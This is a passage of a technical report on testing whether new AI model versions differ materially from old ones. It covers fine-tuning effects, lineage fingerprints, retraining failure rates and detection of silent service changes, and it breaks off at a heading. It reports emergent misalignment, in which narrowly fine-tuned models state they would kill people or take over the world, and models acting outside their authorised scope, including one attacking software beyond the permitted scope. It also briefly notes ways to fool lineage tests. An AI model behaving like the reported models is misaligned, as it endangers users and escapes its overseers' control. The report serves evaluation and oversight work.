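Suppose the hospital runs both versions on 300 past cases, and a language model proposes that the new version "is more reassuring and gives less detail about complications". Nobody can set a margin for a description like that. The hospital has already decided that writing style is immaterial, so the staff drop the part about reassurance. They turn the part about complications into a yes-or-no question: does the summary name at least one symptom that should bring the patient back to hospital? Two nurses answer the question separately for 50 summaries and reword it until they almost always agree. In the original 300 cases, the old version left out the warning in 9 (3%) and the new one in 27 (9%).

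When a summary omits the warning, a nurse has to phone the patient, which takes 10 minutes. The nurses have 5 spare hours a month, enough for 30 calls. That is 1.5% of the 2,000 summaries written each month, so the margin is an increase of 1.5 percentage points in the omission rate. The person who sets the margin should not have seen the 3% and 9% figures.

The staff then run both versions on 1,500 new cases, a number they choose with the usual calculations for comparing rates:

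| | New version includes the warning | New version omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version includes it | 1,365 | 75 |
| Old version omits it | 30 | 30 |

The old version omits the warning in 4% of cases and the new one in 7%. This 3-point gap is half the gap in the first 300 cases. Gaps found by a search often shrink like this, because a search tends to pick out differences that chance has exaggerated. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.1 points, which is entirely above the margin, so the difference is material. The hospital adds the question to its tests for later versions.

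## Account for fine-tuning, retraining and small updates

The tests described so far compare how two versions behave, however the developer got from one to the other. Testers also need to know the new version's lineage, the chain of checkpoints the developer derived it from, because lineage affects who is responsible for the model and which known faults to look for. But lineage is a poor guide to behaviour, since a model can inherit almost everything from its predecessor and still behave very differently, and models that share no weights can behave much alike.

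### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model produced statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that arises from training on a narrow task.

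Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, so that comparing the copies would exclude the effects of fine-tuning in general. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and an automated judge rated the answers from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure copy described hunting the person down with a gun.

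GPT-4o became misaligned again. Misaligned answers rose by 13.4 percentage points on the sentences and by 23.1 points on a separate test of deception. The open-weight models varied much more, even between two training runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training:

| Model | Weights | Gap in rating, run 1 | Gap in rating, run 2 |
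|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 training steps, with no statistically significant gap in misalignment between the copies. The paper concludes that stopping early eliminates the problem, but it classifies a checkpoint as safe if the gap is not statistically significant. An equivalence test would have been better evidence, because a real gap can be too small to detect with 720 answers.

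Other training data can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. A company that tested only the model's financial advice would have missed most of this change.

### What causes the effect, and how robust it is

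Researchers disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three explanations: the training strengthens a harmful "persona" already in the model, the model infers a harmful intent from the examples, or the cause lies in the training process.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona explanation. It identified a small set of directions in the model's activations. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced broad misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will later draw misaligned answers. Both results suggest that fine-tuning can bring out behaviour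 whose basis was already present in the predecessor.

The size of the effect is less certain. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study found misalignment in 20% of answers to eight questions its researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions they had chosen beforehand. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the rate shifts substantially when different judges rate the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but its researchers then noticed that the good and bad examples differed in length. After they evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

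A small fine-tune sometimes changes a model's behaviour on subjects it didn't cover. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on 5,400 examples, which takes far less than the European Commission's limit of one third of the original training compute. Testers comparing versions should therefore include prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, however little training the developer reports.

### Separately trained models that behave alike

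Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compared 32 open-weight models by giving them 250 factual prompts and recording the 20 tokens that each model ranked most likely to come next. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of 20 share 10 tokens, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. They also subtracted the overlap that arises merely because models favour common words:

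| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one company | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known connection | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models in the top row were trained separately on identical text, and they resembled each other at least as much as the fine-tuned models resembled their own bases. With only three pairs in each group, the order of the top two rows could easily change. The fine-tuned models were also extreme cases, because DeepSeek had trained them heavily to write out long reasoning. The base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B, which were separated by a milder change, had a much higher overlap of 0.81.

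Shared data does seem to have a real effect. Cerebras trained its own models on the same text as the models in the top row, but with a different recipe and a different way of splitting text into tokens. In a further comparison of the models' final outputs, the two groups had a corrected overlap of 0.35, against 0.15 for unrelated models. Models can therefore behave similarly because they were trained on the same text, even if neither descends from the other.

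### What lineage tests look for

A lineage test establishes where a model came from, so it needs traits that an update is unlikely to change and that unrelated models are unlikely to share. A good one should give nearly the same result before and after fine-tuning, which would make it useless for detecting the fine-tuning. Testers who want to decide whether the new version is distinct should instead measure traits that the update may have changed.

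Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the way a model represents requests it ought to refuse. They give it a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and average its activations at the end of the prompts in each set. At each layer, or stage of the model's calculation, they compute

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

where each μ is an average list of activations. The result, r, is a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. They average r over the middle layers and measure how closely two models' directions agree, on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated.

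Fine-tuned copies scored between 0.68 and 0.93 against their bases, while separately trained models scored below 0.1. In one test, the method matched all 76 derived models to the right one of six families. It gave weaker matches after more drastic changes. Copies that attackers had trained to stop refusing scored about 0.5, and a copy of Llama that its developers had pruned by removing many of its weights scored only about 0.3 against other derivatives of the same model.

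Stemma, a method by Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, works more like a teacher who suspects copying. Shared correct answers prove little, but shared odd mistakes are suspicious. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 that meet these conditions:

- The original model gives the same answer when the options appear in a different order.
- It prefers that answer by a wide margin, so a little further training is unlikely to change it.
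- The answer is wrong, and an unrelated model seldom chooses it.

The score is the share of those answers that the suspect model repeats. In one illustration, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B repeated 39 of 40 answers, while a small, separately trained Qwen3 model repeated 10. With 40 random questions, the fine-tuned copy repeated 32 answers and the Qwen3 model repeated 21.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models. Its AUC was 0.967, meaning that a randomly chosen related pair had a 96.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.995 on pairs in which the suspect model might run with a different system prompt, different sampling settings or a search tool. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs in the main test.

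Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high for a wide search. If 10 of 1,000 suspect models are related to the original, a test that correctly flags about 9 of them would also wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the flagged models would be unrelated to the original.

### Fingerprints in the weights

Testers who have both sets of weights don't need any prompts. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compute the overall size of each block of weights in a layer:

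t = √(Σ w²)

where the sum runs over every weight w in the block. A block with only two weights, 3 and 4, would have a size of 5. Listing the sizes from the first layer to the last gives a profile of the model, and the correlation between two models' profiles is called the Trace score. Fine-tuning changes the profile so little that related models score almost 1.

They also propose a measure called subspace alignment, which compares the main directions of the weights instead of their size and is sensitive to further training:

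| Pair | Trace | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and a copy fine-tuned on 10% of a small dataset | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a copy fine-tuned on all of it | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's chat version | 0.997 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-4B and its official instruction-tuned version | 0.998 | 0.208 |

Trace helps identify a model's family, and subspace alignment helps estimate how heavily the developer has retrained a model within it. Neither measures behaviour, so nobody could derive a hospital's margin from a subspace alignment of 0.889.

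### Finding the exact parent

It is harder to identify a model's parent than its family. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, present a method called BReF, which makes small edits to multiple-choice questions, such as added noise or altered formatting, and records how each edit shifts the model's probabilities for the options A to D:

response = log(probability after the edit) − log(probability before it)

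BReF uses 971 questions and 13 edits. If an edit raises the probability of answer B from 20% to 40%, the response for B is log 2, or about 0.69. For each pair of models, BReF picks the 25 questions on which both respond most strongly and checks whether they respond in the same direction.

Zeng and colleagues tested BReF on 22 models with documented parents, and it ranked the true parent first every time. It also separated parents from models of other families perfectly, but its AUC for separating parents from other members of the same family was only 0.897. These results are compatible because scores can vary from model to model. Suppose one model scores 0.95 with its parent and 0.90 with a sibling, while another scores 0.88 with its parent and 0.80 with a sibling. Each parent ranks first, but any threshold low enough to accept the second parent also accepts the first model's sibling.

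A perfect record on 22 cases is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 87% at 95% confidence, if the cases were independent. The true parent was on the list of candidates in every case, which won't always happen in practice. When Wu and colleagues removed the true parent from their list in *TokenPrint*, their method still ranked a relative from the same developer first in all five cases. With the parent on the list, the method ranked the parent first only once. Zeng and colleagues warn that a BReF score is not by itself proof of lineage.

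They also tried to find the parents with Model Equality Testing, Gao and colleagues' test for comparing output distributions, which identified 14 of the 22. A measure of how far two models' outputs differ can hint at lineage, but it was made for another purpose and identifies parents less reliably.

| Method | Access needed | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal directions | Internal activations of both models | Matching a model to its family | Weaker if the developer has pruned the model or removed its safeguards |
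| Stemma | Token scores from the original, text from the suspect | Checking a model behind a commercial service | A dishonest provider could retrain the model on the public questions |
| Trace | Weights of both models | Matching a model to its family | Cannot tell close relatives apart |
| BReF | Probabilities of the answer options from both models | Ranking possible parents | Scores of parents and other relatives overlap |

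A hospital that buys two closed versions usually can't use any of these, so it has to ask the developer for records of their lineage. An independent evaluator with access to the weights could check those records.

### A verdict for each combination

Lineage and behaviour answer separate questions, so a certificate should record both:

| | Every trait within its margin | At least one trait outside its margin |
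|---|---|---|
| **Derived from the predecessor** | An update. The existing approval can carry over for this use. | A materially distinct derivative. Reassess it, and check it for the predecessor's known faults. |
| **Trained separately** | A substitute. It can replace the old version for this use, but needs its own documentation and its own search for faults. | A different model. Assess it in full. |

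An inconclusive test result belongs in neither column. Some models also don't fit any single row. A distilled model, for example, may behave like the model that generated its training data without inheriting that model's weights. In such cases, the certificate should describe the relationship between the models instead of assigning it a category.

How the new model behaves (the column) matters more to the hospital than whether it descends from the old one (the row). Extra dosage errors cause doctors the same inconvenience either way. Lineage matters more to a company that licensed the original weights, or to a regulator deciding who must document the model. Knowing the lineage also helps the hospital plan its tests. If security researchers have found a way around the predecessor's safeguards, testers should start by trying the same attack on any derivative.

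### Varieties that are distinct but still dependent

Plant breeders have dealt for decades with varieties that are distinct from earlier ones but still dependent on them. The law has long allowed breeders to use a protected variety to breed new ones. Cooley's *UPOV Releases Explanatory Notes Further Defining Protection for Essentially Derived Varieties*, a law firm's summary, explains that this left the original breeder almost powerless against minor variants. In 1991 UPOV's members therefore extended the breeder's rights to "essentially derived" varieties. If the original variety is protected, selling one derived from it in this way requires the original breeder's permission, however distinct the new one is.

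UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023) cover several problems that also arise with AI models. A variety with a single parent, such as one made by editing the parent's genome, always counts as predominantly derived from that parent. A fine-tuned model is much like such a variety. If a variety has several parents, the authorities may need a threshold of genetic similarity, and a model made by merging the weights of others would raise the same difficulty.

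UPOV also warns in the notes that high similarity does not prove derivation. Breeders who select for the same traits from a common stock of plants can independently produce nearly the same variety, which UPOV calls "convergent breeding". Models trained separately on the same text can likewise end up very similar without one being derived from the other.

UPOV's 2017 notes suggested that the differences between a derived plant variety and the initial variety should be "one or very few", but its 2023 notes set no upper limit and allow changes even to essential characteristics. Under the 2023 approach, changed behaviour alone, however extensive, would not stop an AI model from counting as derived from its predecessor. The notes are not binding, and they apply only to plants.

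### Repeating the same training

So far, this report has treated the new version as a single checkpoint. But a provider that fine-tunes a model for each customer, or retrains it every month on fresh data, produces a new checkpoint each time, and the results vary. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) call the method of producing these checkpoints a recipe, which includes the base model, the training data, the procedure, the software and anything else that determines the result except chance. Each run of a recipe is like one plant grown from a batch of seed, and a failed run is like an off-type, a plant that doesn't match its variety.

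Choi and colleagues looked at the model cards (documents published with a model) for 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. Many cards list detailed training settings, including the random seed, but only three report results from more than one run, and none reports how often a run fails.

One study trained detectors for false answers to see how much this matters. It combined nine base models with four amounts of training data to make 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs. A run failed if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers, was below 70%.

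One recipe used RoBERTa-large, an older model with 355 million weights. Most of its runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, and several did little better than guessing. Almost no run scored close to the mean of 88%. Among the 27 recipes with a mean above 70%, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs.

These failure rates don't transfer directly to modern chatbots. The base models had at most 14.8 billion weights, more than half had fewer than 400 million, and the task was narrow. But large models can also vary between runs. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the same recipe made Llama 3.1 70B significantly misaligned in one run but not in the other.

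### What 59 clean runs can establish

Choi and colleagues propose that developers publish a "recipe card" with the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is calculated the same way as for rare behaviour that never appears in a test. A recipe that fails 5% of the time has a 4.85% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of producing 59 clean runs, so 59 clean runs support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence.

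In general, the upper limit after N clean runs is

U = 1 − δ^(1/N)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. For N = 59 and δ = 0.05, U is 4.95%. If some runs fail, U is the highest failure rate at which a result this good or better would still have a probability of at least δ. Stricter claims need many more runs:

| Claim about the failure rate | Confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 90% | 22 |
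| At most 5% | 95% | 59 |
| At most 1% | 99% | 459 |

The developer has to fix the number of runs and the pass mark in advance, and count every run. A good recipe can still fail the test. With 59 runs, a recipe that fails in 5% of runs would have only a 43% chance of demonstrating, at 90% confidence, that its failure rate is at most 10%. It would need 128 runs for an 80% chance.

The result applies only to the data on which the developer ran the recipe. A recipe for BERT-base, another small model, did not fail in any of 59 runs on questions and answers. When Choi and colleagues used the same recipe on dialogues, 20 of 29 runs failed. If a provider retrains its model on the hospital's own records, failure counts from other customers' data are weak evidence of how often that retraining will fail.

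The method is practical only when training takes fairly little compute. The 59 runs took about 7 minutes for BERT-base and 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B on the researchers' hardware. A developer is unlikely to train a frontier model 59 times to count failures, but it might be able to repeat a short fine-tuning stage.

### Should a certificate cover a checkpoint or a recipe?

A certificate that permits use should cover one checkpoint in one configuration, because that is what the testers examined. A low failure rate across retraining runs doesn't show that the latest run succeeded. If 2% of retrained models fail, a hospital could still receive one of them.

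A statement about the recipe is a useful supplement when the provider plans to retrain often, because it helps the hospital decide whether to adopt the service and how many rejected versions to expect. The hospital can define a failed run as one that exceeds any of its margins for dosage errors, omitted allergies or refusals. After 59 runs without a failure, the provider could claim that fewer than 5% of its monthly versions will fail if the data stay similar. The staff would still test each version before using it.

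Testers also need several training runs of each recipe if they want to attribute a difference to the training recipe. Suppose scores vary between runs of a recipe with a standard deviation of 2 points, and one checkpoint from a new recipe scores 3 points above one from the old. With enough test items, the testers can be sure the new checkpoint is better. But the standard error for the difference between the recipes is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points, so the new recipe may be no better. Ten runs of each would reduce that error to 0.9 points.

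### Small updates that add up

Suppose the hospital accepts a loss of up to 3 points on some test, and the provider makes four updates that each lose 2 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the scores as exact:

| Version | Score | Compared with the version before | Compared with the last fully assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully assessed | 90% | | |
| Update 1 | 88% | −2, passes | −2, passes |
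| Update 2 | 86% | −2, passes | −4, fails |
| Update 3 | 84% | −2, passes | −6, fails |
| Update 4 | 82% | −2, passes | −8, fails |

In this example, only the comparison with the last fully assessed version detects the drift, and it does so at the second update. That baseline should change only after another full assessment. If the hospital replaced it whenever an update passed, both comparisons would be against the same version.

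UPOV's notes treat a plant variety as essentially derived from the original even if several other derived varieties lie between them. Similarly, a model twenty updates after the first is still its descendant, but it may no longer be close enough for the first model's approval to apply.

Test scores contain error, so a small test can miss a real loss. If churn is 12%, testers need about 3,200 items for an even chance of showing that a 2-point loss is within a 3-point margin. With 200 items, the result would usually be inconclusive. A hospital that treated "no significant difference" as a pass would let through many such losses over successive updates.

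Frequent testing also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose each of 12 monthly updates is just bad enough to fail, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken pass in the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A Bonferroni correction would lower the 5% to about 0.4% per test, but the hospital would then need more cases for each test, so fewer, larger updates would be easier to check.

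Comparing the listed traits with the baseline still won't reveal slow changes in other behaviour. The hospital should therefore repeat the open-ended search for differences periodically, comparing against the last fully assessed version as well as the latest one. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar safeguard in its rule about six months of accumulated improvements.

### What a version number reveals

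Version numbers are a poor guide to which updates are small. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A rule that exempted seemingly minor steps, such as 6 to 6.1, from testing would have exempted this model.

A small update can also come with a large apparent improvement. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked software outside the permitted scope, but Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

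Version numbers also aren't enough to choose which predecessor to compare against. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Its predecessor by number is GPT-6.1, but a customer who has only used GPT-6 needs a comparison with GPT-6. Testers also can't tell from the number whether OpenAI trained 6.2 from the 6.1 checkpoint or an earlier one. They should ask the developer what it changed and which checkpoint it started from.

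### Approving changes in advance

A full reassessment after every monthly update would be expensive, and medical device regulators have a partial solution. As Choi and colleagues explain, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes (such as retraining on new data), how it will make and test them, and the criteria that each new version must meet. A change that follows the plan needs no new marketing submission. If a version misses the criteria, the FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not release that version.

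The EU's AI Act allows something similar, because a change that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment is not a "substantial modification". Choi and colleagues point out that neither system explicitly addresses how often retraining fails. They suggest adding a recipe card to the plan so the regulator can see in advance how many versions are likely to miss the criteria.

A plan for the hospital's model could look like this:

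| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Monthly fine-tuning of the same base model on corrected discharge summaries |
| Changes outside the plan | A new base model, new tools, different safeguards or a new purpose |
| Test | The same type of cases each month, compared with the last fully assessed version |
| Criteria | The hospital's margins for dosage errors, omitted allergies, refusals and missing warnings |
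| If a version fails | Keep the current version, record the result and look for the cause |
| Full reassessment | Once a year, or after any change outside the plan |

The criteria in such a plan cover only the problems its writers foresaw. Emergent misalignment is a reason to include some tests unrelated to the planned change. A model fine-tuned on discharge summaries could meet all four of the hospital's margins and still start giving dangerous answers when a doctor asks it about something else. The plan should therefore include a fixed set of general safety prompts, with its own margin, and require the provider to run them every month.

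## Check that the tested version stays the same

A change control plan covers updates a provider decides to make. A provider can also change a model's behaviour without telling customers, and sometimes without noticing. The hospital's test results apply only while the service its doctors use stays the same, so somebody has to keep checking it.

### How a service changes under the same name

The provider may redirect a model name to a different model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together recorded the switch in its public changelog, but a customer who never read it could easily have assumed that a name ending in "v0.3" meant a fixed snapshot. The system prompt can also change. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered system prompts because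 of rogue employees or bad updates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes both the Together and Grok cases.

Serving software can also fail while the weights and the prompt stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
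- A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English could contain a Thai word.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The routing fault affected customers unevenly. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted, and their follow-up messages were likely to reach the same wrong server. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A tester who sent 200 messages in one conversation might have had nearly all or none of them misrouted. Checks should therefore use separate conversations and the same access route as the hospital.

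Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use.

In a similar case in 2026, the model and its servers worked normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

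| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | After an hour's idleness, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | The tool became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

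Anthropic had tested the new prompt line internally for weeks and found no harm. It found the 3% fall only when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that an AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, so a monitor on the API would have correctly reported no change while Claude Code got worse. The new prompt line also made comparisons between versions less reliable. Anthropic introduced it on the day it released Opus 4.7 and applied it to Opus 4.6 as well, so anyone who compared the two in Claude Code over the next four days used a prompt that Anthropic then withdrew.

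In both years, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The hospital should therefore give doctors an easy way to report odd summaries, and count the reports.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

Concern about model drift dates back to at least 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. Dima and colleagues note that performance improved on some tasks and worsened on others. The most widely noticed result was a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers, from 84% to 51%.

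Critics objected that the first version of the test contained only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, although neither can tell primes from other numbers. A switch from the first habit to the second then looks like a large loss of ability. The 84% and 51% figures come from a revised test that also included non-prime numbers. If primes and non-primes were equally common in that test, a model that gave the same answer every time would score about 50%, so the 51% may reflect a new habit of answering without working the problem out.

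GPT-4's behaviour did change, even if this objection is right, and software that relied on the old answers could have broken. But the study is not evidence of a silent change, because it compared two openly different versions, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. Testers can avoid the same dispute by making each possible answer correct for some of the questions and reporting how often each version gives each answer.

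### Why near-ties reveal small changes

Repeating a full benchmark every day is expensive. DailyBench, which monitored five models this way, stopped after 40 days because of the cost. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chauvin and colleagues presented a much cheaper method called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the most probable start of the answer.

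Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so the model starts its answer with each of them half the time. A slight change to the weights then raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.5%, and testers would need about 157,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to 88%, and about 20 answers from each version are enough.

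Chauvin and colleagues prove a general result about this effect. In the simplest case, with only two possible tokens, the sensitivity of one answer to a small change in the gap between their scores is

sensitivity = p(1 − p) / T²

where p is the probability of the first token and T is the temperature. This is a squared signal-to-noise ratio, so doubling it halves the number of answers needed. If the tokens tie, p stays at 0.5 and the sensitivity is 0.25 / T², which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is ahead, p approaches 1 so quickly that the top of the fraction shrinks much faster than the bottom, and the sensitivity vanishes:

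| Temperature | Two tokens tied | One token ahead by a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0000008 |

In the right-hand column, the model gives its most likely output almost every time at low temperatures, before and after a small change, so the tester sees no difference.

### How B3IT works

The method has four steps:

1. Send the model many very short prompts, about one token each, at the lowest temperature the provider allows. Send each prompt three times.
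2. Keep a prompt as a border input if its three answers do not all start with the same token.
3. Send each border input another 50 times and record how often each token appears. This is the reference.
4. At each later check, send the border inputs again a few times and compare the answers with the reference.

Rounding and run-to-run variation make exact ties fairly common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs with fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services they tested.

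They chose three samples per prompt to minimise the cost of the search. With a perfect two-way tie, three answers are all the same 25% of the time, so three samples find 75% of border inputs, compared with 50% for two samples and 87.5% for four. But each extra sample also costs money on prompts with no tie. If 2% of prompts are border inputs, and testers stop as soon as two answers differ, finding one takes an average of 199 requests with three samples per prompt, slightly fewer than the 200 with two and well below the 227 with four.

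The basic rule is to report a change if any token appears in one set of answers but not the other. When a change breaks a tie, one of the two tokens usually disappears, so the rule almost never misses such a change. But an unchanged model can fail to produce one of the tokens by chance. With two tied tokens and three new answers, this happens 25% of the time. If testers check five independent border inputs and act on any mismatch, they get a false alarm in 76% of checks. Eight new answers per input would reduce that to about 4%.

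In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues use a steadier measure, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, while a two-to-one split gives 0.17. They average this distance over five border inputs. An unchanged model would reach 0.5 on all five in about 1 check in 1,000 (0.25⁵).

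### How well it works

To measure accuracy, the researchers made altered copies of nine open-weight models with up to 9 billion weights. They fine-tuned some, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They report how well each method tells an altered copy from the original as an AUC, on which guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | Cost per year | AUC |
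|---|---|---|
| B3IT | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.61 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, with more requests | $67 | 0.88 |

The claim that B3IT is 30 times cheaper is based on its cost of $2.20, compared with $67. Its average AUC of 0.90 includes results for some very small changes. For a single step of fine-tuning on one example, the AUC was 0.87.

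These figures don't give B3IT's false-alarm rate or power, because an AUC summarises all possible thresholds. The hospital would have to choose a threshold and run its own same-against-same test to measure the false-alarm rate. B3IT's developers also ran the competing methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints when they tried 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% when they tried 2,000. The share reached 78% when they included models that must reason before they answer, which cost more per request. They chose inexpensive endpoints, so the proportions may differ for the most advanced models.

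They tested for changes separately from the search, using an earlier set of 93 endpoints. They found border inputs on 53 of them and checked those once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this criterion, including the one that Together had redirected. Nobody has confirmed what caused the other seven changes, although two may reflect a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model.

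B3IT is best at detecting changes that affect every request. A check that asks for three answers to each of five inputs sends 15 requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a check of that size would have had only about an 11% chance of including any affected requests, and when it did, it would usually have included just one. To detect faults like that, the hospital needs larger samples or a test for mixtures, such as API-TAIL.

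### Log-probability tracking

Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These are much more informative than the token alone. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, uses them in a test that needs only the prompt "x" and one token of output. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages each token's value over several requests and computes

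S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are the old and new averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. If two tokens averaged −0.50 and −1.20 before and −0.53 and −1.10 now, S is (0.03 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.065. A permutation test then shows whether chance could explain a value that large.

| | B3IT | Log-probability tracking |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must supply | The first token of the answer, at a low temperature | Log-probabilities |
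| Where it works | 78% of 131 endpoints | 23% of 710 endpoints |
| Cost per year of hourly checks | $2.20 | $0.14 |
| AUC | 0.90 on nine models | 0.92 on five models |

The two studies used different sets of models and changes, so the difference in AUC is only weak evidence that one method is better. Log-probability tracking is the better choice where the provider offers the data, mainly because it is so cheap. Both methods use only the start of an answer, so they could miss a change that only made answers end sooner. Chauvin and colleagues also found that changes made by training a common type of adapter are harder to detect than those made by ordinary fine-tuning, because they alter the weights much less.

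The researchers applied the test every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them involving open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

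### False alarms from daily checks

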